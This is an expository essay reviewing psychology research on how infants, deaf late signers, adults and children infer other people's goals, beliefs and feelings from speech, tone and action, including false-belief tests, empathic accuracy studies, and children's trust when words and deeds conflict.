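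Infants can recognize communication even without a human voice. In *Communicative mind-reading in preverbal infants*, Tauzin and Gergely (2018) showed 13-month-olds two unfamiliar agents that exchanged sequences of tones. When the sequences varied, infants inferred that an agent who knew something relevant to the other's goal had passed it on. When the agents repeated identical sequences, which could not convey new information, infants did not infer this. Speech may be the clearest case of a signal that people produce to inform, and infants seem to recognize other such signals by how they fit the situation.

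### "There!" and "Whoops!"

People also comment on their own actions as they perform them. In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) had an adult perform pairs of actions on objects, which then did something interesting. She said "There!" after some actions, as if she had meant them, and "Whoops!" after others. When the 20 infants had a turn, they copied almost twice as many "There!" actions as "Whoops!" actions.

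A remark such as "Whoops!" can settle whether an act was deliberate when the movement alone doesn't. Suppose a woman's hand hits a switch and a light comes on. From the movement alone, an observer thinks it equally likely that she meant to do it or slipped. If people say "Whoops!" after 60% of slips and 2% of deliberate acts, hearing it should make the observer about 97% sure that she slipped.

Infants may not need to know the word. Medical Xpress (2012) reports a study in which Elena Sakkalou and Merideth Gattis tested toddlers in English and then in Greek, which none of them had heard before. The toddlers copied the deliberate actions more often in both languages, so tone of voice was enough. Tone can also show what a speaker wants from the listener. In *Twelve-month-olds understand social intentions based on prosody and gesture shape* (Esteve-Gibert, Prieto and Liszkowski, 2017), adults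 drew infants' attention to an object with the same words but different intonation and hand shapes. Infants mostly handed the object over when the adult was requesting it, looked at it when she was sharing her interest, and searched when she was telling them about something hidden.

Copying does not prove that infants understand accidents. "There!" sounds pleased and "Whoops!" sounds dismayed, so an infant who copies whatever adults seem happy about would behave the same way. Saying the words in Greek does not rule this out, because the tone remains. But even an infant who recognizes only that the adult is pleased has learned something about the adult that the movement did not reveal.

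### Meeting language late

Researchers who ask whether language trains observers usually study theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. They most often use false-belief tests. In the version that Scientific American describes, two boys put a toy under a bed, one leaves, and the other moves it. The person taking the test must work out that the boy who left will look under the bed. Children generally pass such tests at around four if the experimenter tells the story in words. *False belief understanding in deaf children* notes that infants seem to pass some versions that measure only where they look, and that researchers dispute what this means.

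Hearing children gain language and experience of other people together, so their effects are hard to separate. However, at least 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom know no sign language when the child is born. Such a child may grow up among affectionate people whose conversations she cannot follow. *Signposts to Development* (Woolfe, Want and Siegal, 2002) compared late signers with native signers, deaf children whose deaf parents had signed to them from birth. Its two studies, with 100 and 39 participants, used thought-bubble pictures to keep verbal demands low. Late signers still lagged behind, whereas native signers show no such delay.

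A more extreme case comes from Nicaragua, where deaf people had no common sign language until the late 1970s. A new center for special education in Managua then brought many of them together, and the pupils began to create a language, which younger pupils learned and enriched. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, followed users of the language for two years. Adults who had learned its early form as children used few signs for mental states, such as "think" and "know", and failed a false-belief test that required little language. Those whose language grew over the two years also improved on the test. Because the adults had decades of social experience, Pyers and Senghas conclude that such experience without enough language does not produce a mature theory of mind.

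Morgan and Kegl, in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, tested 22 signers aged 7 to 39 from a school on Nicaragua's Atlantic coast. In one picture, a boy thinks he has hooked a fish but has caught an old boot, and the signer has to pick what belongs in his thought bubble. Ten of the 11 who had been exposed to the sign language by age ten passed, compared with four of the 11 exposed later. Years of signing experience made no difference, which suggests that the age at which people first encounter language matters.

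Some deaf Nicaraguans, called homesigners, never join the signing community and communicate with their families in their own gestures. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four homesigners, aged 26 to 35, and two other groups. In one task, each participant chose a plate of four cookies over plates of one and two, then discovered that the four were ceramic. In another, the participant matched a matchbox with a candle or cigarettes and found a key inside. The participant then predicted, for a small payment, what a newcomer would choose.

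| | First language | Average schooling | Passed cookie test | Passed matchbox test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | None, only homemade gestures | 0.5 years | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First signers of the Nicaraguan language | An emerging language, from age 2 to 5 | 10.5 years | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | Spanish, from birth | 0.4 years | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners consistently predicted that the newcomer would act on what was actually true, taking the plate with two real cookies or matching the matchbox with a padlock or lockbox. But they were as good as the other groups at working out what another person saw from a different position.

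Four homesigners are too few to support much on their own. If they were as good at these tests as the Spanish speakers, all four would fail the cookie test about one time in 16 and the matchbox test about one time in seven. The Spanish speakers' results also cast doubt on the view that only language matters, since at least half of them failed each test despite having a full language from birth. Gagne and Coppola suggest that schooling and meeting a wide range of people may help too. They also point out that deaf people are used to being around hearing people who know things they do not, so participants may have credited a hearing newcomer with too much knowledge.

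Evidence from richer countries is consistent with the Nicaraguan studies, though less dramatic. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure* reports brain scans of 33 children and 36 adults who were fluent in American Sign Language. In the 12 deaf children who were first exposed to the language up to seven years late, a brain area that comes to specialize in others' thoughts responded less selectively than in native signers of the same age. Its responses resembled those of younger children who had been using language for about as long.

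*Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (Martín, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 97 papers. Hearing participants did better in 57 of the 88 that compared them with deaf participants, and the other 31 found no difference or mixed results. These counts don't show how large the delay is. Many of the deaf participants had hearing devices or early access to sign, so we would expect varied results across papers if access to language matters. But another review, *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, describes a study in which the age at which deaf young adults learned to sign did not predict their scores. That study used advanced tests, such as understanding sarcasm, and probably gave them in writing, so reading ability may have affected the results.

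### What late signers understand about goals

Nearly all of this evidence concerns false beliefs, but a person can understand goals without understanding false beliefs. Martín and colleagues cite a review of 830 studies of hearing children, of which 75.5% included a test of beliefs and only 4.3% measured understanding of intentions. They found that research on deaf people also concentrates on false beliefs.

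The most direct test of goal understanding produced a different result from the belief tests. In *Are "late-signing" deaf children "mindblind"?*, Want and Gattis (2005) had 15 late signers and 19 native signers imitate another person's actions. Both groups' responses showed that they took the actions to be aimed at goals. Want and Gattis conclude that late signing does not impair this part of understanding minds.

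Morgan and Kegl's signers also retold a silent cartoon in which Mr Koumal sees a rich woman drop some banknotes and argues with himself, as devil and angel, about whether to keep them. Fluent adult signers mentioned eight mental states. Signers who had met the language by age ten mentioned 6.55 on average and later learners 5.64, a difference well within chance. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they mentioned desires, decisions and purposes, but they did differ in mentioning that a character lacked knowledge or was deceived. Of the eight people who had failed the false-belief test, only three mentioned that the woman did not notice her loss, and only two mentioned that a beggar later took the money without Mr Koumal noticing.

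Retelling a story is an easier test than predicting what someone will do, because the cartoon shows what happens and a signer may have learned stock descriptions. The late learners had also been signing for at least two years by then. Homesigners provide better evidence of what people can understand without a shared language. In Gagne and Coppola's cookie test, all four homesigners correctly predicted that the newcomer would switch to the two real cookies after discovering the fakes. They could have assumed that he wanted what they wanted, so the result is modest evidence that they understood his goal. Along with the results from infants and apes, it suggests that people can recognize simple goals without much help from language.

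### Grammar or conversation?

Late signers miss out on both grammar and conversation, and psychologists disagree about which explains their delay in understanding false beliefs. On the grammatical account, the crucial step is mastering sentences that put one claim inside another, such as "John thinks that the toy is under the bed", which gives children a way to represent a mistaken belief. Such a sentence can be true even when the toy is not under the bed. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* cites studies of deaf children in which understanding these sentences predicted success on false-belief tests, even when the tests required hardly any language. But vocabulary also predicted success, and Morgan and Kegl cite work on other languages, including Cantonese, as evidence against a unique role for grammar.

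The conversational account holds that children learn about minds because people talk to them about minds. When hearing mothers used words like "think", "know" and "hope" more often while looking at picture books with their three- and four-year-olds, the children later did better on theory-of-mind tests. Hearing parents of deaf children often struggle to hold their child's attention or keep an exchange going, especially on abstract topics. *Theory of Mind and Reading Comprehension in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Signing Children* found a theory-of-mind delay even in children whose parents mainly signed with them and who signed better than the rest of the sample. The researchers could only suggest that the quality of the interaction caused the delay, because they took their comparison groups from earlier studies and did not observe the families.

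Conversation seems to explain more of the evidence than grammar does. The Nicaraguan late learners' stories were about as linguistically complex as the early learners' stories, yet left out ignorance and deception. The unschooled Spanish speakers had the grammar from birth, and many still failed. But the two explanations overlap, since a family can hardly discuss someone's false belief without some way to express it. An experiment that taught late signers the grammar without the conversation, or the reverse, would be more informative than further correlations.

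The answer affects how much of their agreement about goals people learn from one another. Grammar would give a child a way to represent any belief, without suggesting which beliefs or wants to attribute to whom. Conversation would also pass on other people's explanations. A child who often hears "he didn't mean it, he was tired" learns that tired people do things they don't want to do. This is a normative assumption that behavior cannot establish, and children whose families explain things differently might learn a different assumption.

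### A silent film and a talking audience

Tests measure the understanding of goals and of false beliefs separately, but observers often need both to interpret an action. Suppose a newcomer chooses four ceramic cookies over two real ones. An observer who realizes that he thinks the ceramic cookies are real will conclude that he wants as many cookies as possible, while one who overlooks his mistake will be baffled or decide that he wants ceramics. The inverse planning formula includes the agent's beliefs in calculating how likely an action is, so an observer who gets those beliefs wrong can infer the wrong goal even when she sees the action clearly. Late signers may therefore be good at inferring the goal of a hand reaching for a toy but bad at inferring the goal of a person acting on a false belief. This is still a prediction, because very few studies have tested deaf people's understanding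 of intentions.

It also complicates the interpretation of any experiment in which adults watch someone without sound and agree about what he wants. They cannot use his words as evidence, but they can still draw on what they learned from years of talking about other people. A researcher can measure what speech adds as evidence by showing the same adults the scene with and without sound. Measuring the effect of that earlier learning would require showing the silent scene to people who grew up with very different access to language.

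## How much do adults learn about others' minds from words, and how much from conduct?

Adults can judge goals from movement alone, and they do so systematically when there are only a few possible goals. Baker and colleagues tested their model of inverse planning on 16 people, who watched a dot move through a simple maze with three points marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each point.

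In the most informative trials, the dot had gone around the wall instead of through the gap, and its latest steps were equally consistent with heading for A or B. Viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since a dot heading for B would have used the gap. If the dot then turned toward B, they quickly changed their minds.

In the best-fitting version of the model, agents occasionally change goals. Its predictions correlated with the viewers' average ratings at .97, where 1 is a perfect match in how the numbers rise and fall and 0 means they are unrelated. A version in which the goal never changes reached only .82, because it treats every change of course as noise. But a crude rule, that the dot's goal is whatever it has just moved toward, reached .96. This rule and the best-fitting version make similar predictions in most trials, and differ clearly only when the earlier path matters.

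These figures measure how well the model predicts people's judgments, not whether those judgments are right. The viewers also had some help from words. Baker and colleagues told them that the dots were intelligent aliens, that each was heading for a goal, and that aliens can't walk through walls. In a second experiment, they added that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go. The viewers then judged as if the aliens were more erratic, and the best-fitting value of β fell from 2 to 0.5. The added sentence may have changed how people assumed the aliens plan, but the second task was also harder, which could explain the drop instead.

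### Chasing, courting and guarding

Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, had pairs of people in Berlin steer two arrowheads around an empty screen. In each round, the experimenters told the pair to act out chasing, fighting, courting, following, guarding or playing, so they knew which intention viewers should identify. Twelve other adults watched recordings and chose among the six. These viewers were right 75% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. They did best on chasing (88%) and worst on guarding (63%), which they mistook for playing a quarter of the time.

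The players and viewers might have shared a local idea of what courting looks like, for example from watching the same cartoons. Barrett and colleagues therefore gave an easier test, with four kinds of movement and two options per question, to 40 German adults and 23 Shuar adults in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Shuar live by hunting and gardening, and these participants had hardly ever used a computer. The Shuar participants scored 79% and the Germans 80%, and the two groups tended to make the same mistakes.

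But 75% probably overstates how well people read ordinary movement. The players knew that a third person was watching and trying to name what they were doing, and all three earned a Deutschmark whenever that person got it right. So the players were moving partly to show what they were doing, like the people in Ho and colleagues' experiments who looped around on safe tiles. The 75% also comes from only the 24 clearest of 240 recordings. In earlier work by the same researchers, which offered no such payments and gave players more exact instructions on how to move, viewers were right 49% of the time.

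People also see goals where there are none. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) describes displays in which arrows move at random but keep pointing at a target. Viewers see something like a pack of wolves chasing a sheep, so they could all agree that they are watching a hunt when there isn't one.

### Guessing what someone was thinking

The psychologist William Ickes and colleagues developed the empathic accuracy method to score how well people guess what someone else is thinking or feeling. Researchers film two people having a conversation. Afterward, each person watches the film alone, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Observers then watch the film, which pauses at the same moments, and write down what they think the person was thinking or feeling. Raters score each guess by how closely it matches what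 the person wrote.

Researchers can find out which cues observers use by removing some of them. *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* (Hall and Schmid Mast, 2007) describes how Gesn and Ickes did this in 1999. Some observers watched a film with sound, some heard only the sound, and others watched the film with the speech electronically filtered, so they could hear the tone of voice but not the words. Observers who could hear the words did about equally well with or without the picture, and far better than those who couldn't, although even those observers achieved some accuracy.

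Filtered speech sounds odd and may distract people, so Hall and Schmid Mast used a transcript and a silent film instead. They filmed pairs of students arguing over which movies of the past decade were most influential. The student who got more of their own choices onto a joint list won $2. Hall and Schmid Mast took 16 excerpts, averaging 28 seconds, each ending in a thought such as "Why am I doing this?" or a feeling such as "bored". Each guess at a thought or feeling could earn up to two points, for a maximum of 32.

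Any test that scores written guesses against written reports may favor people who heard words. Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009), in *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*, avoided this by using a slider. They filmed 14 people talking about emotional events in their lives and used recordings of 11. Each speaker then watched their own recording and moved the slider to show how good or bad they had felt from moment to moment. Ninety-three observers rated the speakers' feelings in the same way while watching or listening, and their accuracy was the correlation between their ratings and the speaker's.

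| What observers received | Hall and Schmid Mast: points out of 32 | Zaki and colleagues: correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and sound | 9.06 | .47 |
| Sound only | 8.86 | .31 |
| Transcript only | 6.12 | not tested |
| Silent picture | 4.15 | .21 |

All of these scores are better than chance. When Hall and Schmid Mast shuffled observers' answers so they no longer matched the excerpts, the average score was 1.89. But observers who saw and heard everything earned only 28% of the possible points.

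The picture added little when observers could already hear the speaker. Observers who watched the silent film scored about 2.3 points above shuffled answers, but adding the picture to the sound raised the score by only 0.2 points, a difference well within chance. Speakers apparently say aloud much of what their faces reveal. Observers who heard the words scored 2.7 points higher than those who read them, so the voice matters too. Those who read the transcript scored two points higher than those who watched the silent film, but with 24 readers and 14 viewers this difference was not reliable. The most direct comparison therefore gives weaker evidence for words than the overall pattern does.

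In the slider study, by contrast, adding the picture to the sound helped a good deal. That comparison is less certain because the observers who got both came from an earlier study by the same research group. *The contribution of linguistic and visual cues to physiological synchrony*, a later experiment with 28 storytellers and 72 observers, also found that people were more accurate when they could hear the speaker, but adding the picture to the sound did not improve their accuracy.

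Faces may reveal little partly because people control them. Speakers who had described themselves as emotionally expressive were easier to read than reserved ones in the silent films of unhappy stories, but not in those of happy stories. Zaki and colleagues suggest that nearly everyone puts on a pleasant face in company, whatever they feel. If so, a smile is weak evidence of what someone feels because they would probably have smiled anyway, like the father beaming over his broccoli.

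Later reviewers agree that words matter most in these tests. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* calls the advantage of verbal information "robust (and remarkably consistent)", despite the popular belief in body language. According to *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*, the few studies that measured both found no relation between how accurately people infer thoughts and feelings and how well they score on common tests of reading nonverbal cues. People who are good at reading facial expressions may therefore be no better than others at inferring thoughts.

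### Asking and imagining

Observers in these experiments could listen but not ask questions. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) compared asking people about their opinions with trying to see things from their point of view. Most people they surveyed expected that taking another person's point of view would work. The researchers found no consistent sign that it did in 24 experiments, on tasks from recognizing fake smiles to predicting a spouse's favorite activities.

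Their 25th experiment also tested asking the other person directly. In each of 104 couples, together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how much the other would agree with 20 opinion statements, on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used any strategy they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest first spent about five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements. The partners then separated, and one marked their own opinions while the other predicted them.

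| Strategy | Correlation with partner's answers | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special strategy | .50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined partner's day | .39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half (two groups) | .65 and .66 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all | .81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Imagining gave people no new evidence, and it may have led them to give too much weight to what came to mind. The drop in correlation from .50 to .39 narrowly missed statistical significance, but people's errors were stronger evidence of lower accuracy. Those who had imagined their partner's day were off by an average of 1.71 points per statement, compared with 1.46 for those with no special strategy.

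Asking about half of the statements improved people's predictions for that half, but on the other half they did no better than people who had asked nothing. This is partly because Eyal and colleagues deliberately chose unrelated statements. In daily life, one answer often helps predict many others. A colleague who learns that Ana is allergic to strawberries can predict how she will respond to many desserts. How much an answer helps depends on how closely a person's wants are related, and on whether the listener knows how they are related.

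People did not seem to notice how much asking had helped. Their average confidence was about 7 out of 10 in every group, and it was unrelated to accuracy. Across the groups, they thought they had predicted 13.7 answers exactly, but they had predicted only 6.2. How certain someone feels about another person's mind is thus a poor guide to whether they have evidence or only an impression.

The .81 came from a task that was largely remembering answers and turning them into numbers, because the partner had answered the same questions aloud a few minutes earlier. Conversation may have changed opinions as well as revealed them, since couples who discussed every statement ended up agreeing with each other more than couples who used no special strategy (.44 against .31). The .50 does not show what people learn from conduct, because ten years together include a great deal of talk.

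### Who decides the right answer?

The experiments on thoughts, feelings and opinions all treat the person's own report as the right answer. Suppose Ben is annoyed after an argument, says that he is fine, and later writes down that he felt fine. An observer who sees his clenched jaw and writes "annoyed" gets no points, while one who believes what he said gets full marks. Observers therefore score well by predicting what Ben will say about himself, and his other remarks are a good guide to that.

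The effect could be large. If people's reports of their feelings correlated with their actual feelings at .7, an observer who knew those feelings perfectly would score only .7, while one who knew nothing about them but could predict the reports would score 1. The slider spares observers from matching one written description to another, but the problem remains because they are still scored against the speaker's own rating.

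People in these studies report their thoughts while watching themselves on film with the sound on, and Hall and Schmid Mast point out that they may partly infer those thoughts from what they hear themselves say. Listeners would then have the same evidence as the people they are judging, while viewers of a silent film would not. Hall and Schmid Mast think this is unlikely to matter much, because the instructions told people to report only what they distinctly remembered, but they can't rule it out. Researchers could check by having some speakers review their film without sound. If silent-film observers were more accurate about those speakers than about the others, part of the advantage of words would come from the method.

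Agreement with a self-report can also arise without any insight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* explains that if two people both tick the middle of every scale, each will seem to understand the other perfectly. Hall and Schmid Mast shuffled the answers, which shows how much of a score comes from such habits.

Self-report is still almost the only evidence of a passing thought like "Why am I doing this?", though whether people are right about their own minds is a separate question. But when researchers choose questions whose answers can be checked without self-report, the ranking of words and other cues can change. In tests that Archer and Akert published in 1977, observers watched a short scene and judged a fact about the people in it, such as which of two had authority over the other. Words contributed little, and visual cues were more useful than sound.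 Hall and Schmid Mast note, however, that the words in such tests are uninformative, so the tests may instead understate how much people learn from words.

### Talking is not much of a test of conduct

The people in the empathic accuracy films were mostly sitting and talking, so turning off the sound removes nearly everything they were doing and leaves posture and facial expressions. The silent films may therefore be a poor test of how much people can learn from conduct. Barrett and colleagues' viewers watched two arrowheads, without faces or voices, but they could see all of the action.

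The two kinds of experiment also measure different things. Each student arguing about movies obviously wanted to get their own choices onto the list, but observers who understood this could still score badly, because they were tested on the students' passing thoughts. Viewers in the movement experiments had to identify goals, and had three or six to choose from, while observers in the empathic accuracy studies had to come up with their own answers. The difference between 75% and 28% therefore doesn't show that people understand arrowheads better than they understand students.

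A fairer test would establish the right answer without asking anyone. Researchers could give each person a sealed card with an errand on it, such as packing a lunch for a child who can't eat nuts, and pay them according to how well they carry it out. They would work alone in a kitchen full of other food, with no reason to make their purpose obvious. Now and then, someone would ask them what they were doing. Some observers would watch a silent film of the work, others would read only the answers, and a third group would get both. All the observers would then say in their own words what they thought was on the card.

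The researchers could then vary what makes real conduct hard to read. Some people might be wrong about where things are kept, others might find a plate of cake on the counter, and others might earn a bonus for misleading anyone who asked. The card would still not determine everything a person wants, since she may rush the job because she would rather be at home. But the score would no longer depend on what she said about herself.

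Earlier studies have done parts of this test. Barrett and colleagues assigned people intentions, though they rewarded them for making those intentions clear. Sumers and colleagues compared messages with demonstrations in an online game where the experimenters decided which objects won points, so the standard didn't depend on anyone's self-report. Messages worked better than demonstrations in that game, which is better evidence for the value of words than the empathic accuracy scores are. But the teachers knew the rule exactly and gained nothing by hiding it, whereas people talking about their own goals are sometimes unsure of them or have reason to hide them.

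## What do children believe when words and deeds conflict?

If Ana says she wants fruit and then takes cake, her words suggest one goal and her actions another. This is puzzling only to someone who expects a person's goals to be consistent. An observer who thought Ana could want fruit and not want it at the same time could accept both pieces of evidence.

Infants seem to expect this kind of coherence by nine months. In *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, Olivier Mascaro and Ágnes Kovács showed infants a film of two gloved hands on a table, with a screen hiding whoever was wearing the gloves. One hand lined up three blocks and reached for a fourth, but the other grabbed its wrist. The screen then rose to show either one person wearing both gloves or two people wearing one each. For a control group, the researchers edited out the fourth block, so the first hand was reaching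 for nothing.

The control group looked longer at two people than at one (15.0 seconds against 11.2), probably because two people give an infant more to look at. Infants who saw one hand keep the other from the block looked about equally long at both (10.4 and 10.8), as if they already suspected that two people were involved. Each group had only 16 infants. In a follow-up, 32 infants saw both films, both now ending with one person. They looked for 14.6 seconds when one hand had kept the other from a block and 9.7 seconds when there was no block, but only infants who saw the conflict first showed this difference.

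Mascaro and Kovács also tested 40 infants aged 15 months with a toy hidden in one of two boxes. An adult pointed to one box and said "It's here!", then pointed to the other and said "Oh! It's here!" Then 27 infants went to the second box first. When a different adult made the second point, only 16 did. Following the latest point can't explain the difference, because the order was the same both times. The infants apparently took the second point as a correction when it came from the same adult and as a disagreement when it came from a different one. The evidence is thin, though, because 27 out of 40 is barely more than chance would readily produce.

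A person who seems to contradict herself may have changed her mind, made a mistake, lied or given in to temptation. An observer who expects people to be coherent can notice the conflict, but cannot tell from that expectation alone which explanation is right. Relying on the later signal works well for finding hidden toys. But if Ana asks for fruit at eleven and takes cake at noon, the same rule implies that she now wants cake, which is wrong if she took it on impulse.

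### Believing words over one's own eyes

Most research on children who face conflicting evidence measures how far they trust a speaker about facts they can check, usually involving toys and machines, rather than about what someone wants. In *Dealing with conflicting information*, Ma and Ganea (2010) had an adult hide a toy while a child watched, then say it was somewhere else. Four- and five-year-olds searched where they had seen it go, but most three-year-olds searched where the adult said it was. Three-year-olds stopped deferring to the adult after they had found a toy by relying on what they saw, or after a single experience of an adult being unreliable.

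Younger children don't simply trust words more than older children do. Blake, Ganea and Harris (2012) describe a study in which an adult told children that an object had moved. Children aged 30 months searched in the new place, but 23-month-olds went back to where they had last seen it. Yet in *The origins of trust* (2022), a series of studies with 208 infants and toddlers, even infants followed a well-informed adult's signal over what they had just seen. That task did not depend on language, so the 23-month-olds in the first study may have trusted the speaker but had trouble using the sentence. In the 2022 studies, toddlers trusted the signal much less when it contradicted something still in view. According to *Children's selective learning from others*, children as young as 16 months also correct adults who call a ball by the wrong name.

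By age four, children weigh how much a speaker knows against how strong the other evidence is. In *Children's Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations*, Bridgers, Buchsbaum and colleagues (2015) showed four- and five-year-olds a machine that played music when certain blocks touched it. A woman said one of two blocks was better at starting it. She told some children she had played with the blocks a lot, and others she was only guessing. She then left, and most children watched someone else try both blocks. The table shows how many sided with her.

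| What children saw after she spoke | She said she knew | She said she was guessing |
|---|---|---|
| No test of the blocks | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Her block worked 2 times in 6, the other 2 times in 3 | 10 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Her block never worked in 6 tries, the other always did | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

This roughly matches Bayes' rule. Suppose the better block works two thirds of the time and the worse one a third. The mixed results are eight times as likely if the woman is wrong as if she is right, so a child who began 89% sure of her should end up undecided. The one-sided results are about 4,000 times as likely if she is wrong, so even a child who began nearly certain of her should conclude that she is wrong.

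The woman then returned with two new blocks and told all the children that she knew which was better. After the mixed results, only about half believed her. They trusted her no more if she had earlier admitted to guessing than if she had been confidently wrong, even though admitting it showed that she knew the limits of her knowledge.

### "I like it"

Children can catch an adult lying about a toy in a box by looking inside. They can't check people's claims about their own wants this way, and politeness often gives people a reason to say something false. Eskritt and Lee (2009), in *Children's informational reliance during inconsistent communication*, tested whether children take this into account. They showed 148 children a film in which Suzy makes cake and punch for her friend Kathy's birthday. When Suzy asks, Kathy says "I like it" in a neutral voice, but when Suzy is out of the room, Kathy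 frowns in disgust. Half of the children saw the frown first.

All of the five-year-olds and most of the four-year-olds said that Kathy didn't like the food. Three-year-olds tended to believe whichever reaction came last. Eskritt and Lee attribute this to the most recent event being the most noticeable. The 15-month-olds similarly treated a second point as a correction, so three-year-olds may have been applying a sensible rule where it didn't apply. But when Eskritt and Lee repeated the experiment with fuller reactions, the order made no reliable difference.

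In that second experiment, with 67 children, Kathy smiled and said she liked the food while Suzy was there, then frowned and said she didn't once she was alone. Four- and five-year-olds still believed the private reaction, so they weren't just trusting faces over words. Three-year-olds answered at chance. Only 15 of the 43 children who were right about both the cake and the punch explained that Kathy didn't want to hurt her friend's feelings.

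A third experiment, with 142 other children, used either words alone or facial expressions alone. Even five-year-olds found it harder to discount a polite sentence than a polite smile. They made no mistakes when Kathy smiled in company and frowned in private, but when she said one thing to Suzy and the opposite to herself, they did better than chance only if the private remark came first.

Eskritt and Lee chose a situation that makes the problem easy for children. Children are familiar with birthday parties, and many have had to look pleased with a present they didn't want. The public and private reactions also came one after the other. Earlier research suggests that when words and expression conflict at the same moment, children rely on the words until they are about nine or ten.

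### A missing experiment

Very few studies seem to set what someone says she wants against what she chooses, and then ask children what she really wants. Researchers have studied the two kinds of evidence separately. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* describes work in which two-year-olds used what characters wanted to predict what they would do. In *Preschoolers' Understanding of Graded Preferences* (Hu, Lucas and colleagues, 2015), a puppet chose one object over an alternative five times out of five, and another object over the same alternative seven times out of ten. When asked which of the two objects the puppet liked more, 25 of 31 preschoolers picked the one it had chosen every time.

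Duckie never said what he liked, but a researcher could have him announce that his favorite is the object he keeps rejecting, sometimes when he is alone and sometimes in front of the friend who made it. If children believed him only when he was alone, they would be taking his reasons for speaking into account.

*Do as I do, not as I say* (Corriveau, Min and colleagues, 2016) came close to testing this. A woman could have one sticker at once or two if she waited, and 84 four- and five-year-olds heard her say that she should or shouldn't wait. She sang, pushed the sticker away and looked elsewhere, and then either held out or rang a bell to end the wait. Of the 42 children who saw her hold out, 21 copied at least one of her techniques on their own turn, compared with seven of the 42 who saw her give up. What she had said made no reliable difference, although all 16 children in a pilot study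 could remember it.

But whatever children thought she wanted, they had a good reason to copy her when she succeeded and not when she failed, because her success suggested that the techniques worked. A child could believe that the woman who rang the bell had sincerely wanted to wait and still see no point in singing. To find out whether children believed this, the researchers would have had to ask them.

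### Promises and preaching

A promise invites the listener to rely on the speaker, so breaking it can change what the listener does next. Kidd and colleagues found that children were less willing to wait for a reward from someone who had broken promises. Pesch and Koenig (2018) adapted that experiment in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*. Seventy-five three- and four-year-olds began an art project with worn crayons. A woman told some of them that she really wanted them to have the best supplies, left the room, and came back with either the supplies or an apology. She did the same with stickers. She then offered each child one marshmallow now, or two if the child waited for her to return.

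Of the 25 children whose supplies had arrived, 18 waited the full 15 minutes, compared with ten of the 25 who had received apologies. Both groups had heard the experimenter express the same good intentions, so the children who gave up sooner were relying on what she had done. They may still have believed that she meant well, since someone can sincerely want to bring stickers and find none left.

In a third group, the woman said that she wanted the best supplies for herself, then brought the child a decent set anyway. Only seven of these 25 children waited. Pesch and Koenig suggest that children lose trust in someone whose actions don't match her words, even when the actions are kinder. But she also told the children that she had kept the very best supplies for herself, which matched what she had said, so they may have thought she was selfish and expected her to keep the marshmallows too.

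The broken promises did not affect whether children believed the woman about where an object was hidden. Pesch and Koenig conclude that trusting a person to keep her word differs from trusting what she says about the world. A simpler explanation is that running out of stickers is weak evidence of whether someone knows where a key is.

Children start later to treat general moral statements as evidence of how the speaker will behave. University of Chicago's *Study finds 7-year-olds start to treat words as a signal* reports experiments by Hannah Hok, Alex Shaw and colleagues with more than 400 children aged four to nine. Children heard about one child who said "Stealing is bad" and another who said something like "Broccoli is gross." From about seven, they expected the child who condemned stealing to be less likely to steal, and thought that child deserved a harsher punishment if they stole.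 Younger children relied much less on the condemnation, though they did expect a child who praised stealing to steal more than one who condemned it.

Older children thus predict that people will behave as they preach, and hold it against them when they don't, as adults often do. Shaw suspects that they object less to inconsistency itself than to people who gain from a false impression.

McGill University's *Experts* (2026) describes a study of honesty in which 127 children aged 5 to 12 heard stories about a parent whose words and actions either agreed or conflicted. When the two conflicted, the children relied more on the parent's actions to predict how another child would behave, and they judged inconsistent parents more negatively. These results show which example they expect a child to follow, but not whether they think a parent who praises honesty and then lies never valued honesty or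 valued it and gave in to temptation.

### Why younger children go by the words

Eskritt and Lee cite a study in which most 15-month-olds acted on tone of voice when it conflicted with the words. As children learn language, they give more weight to what people say, and only later return to tone and expression when something seems wrong. The shift from words to deeds with age is therefore not steady.

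One explanation is that young children trust communication by default. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* describes an experiment by Jaswal and colleagues in which a woman misled three-year-olds about where a sticker was hidden, either by telling them or by placing an arrow. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the other place, while those who heard her speak kept searching where she said. In a similar study, three-year-olds were slower to give up on a misleading pointing gesture than on a misleading marker, so the default may cover familiar gestures as well as speech. But children who still trust the woman can also decide that they have misunderstood what an arrow means, which is much harder to do with a plain sentence.

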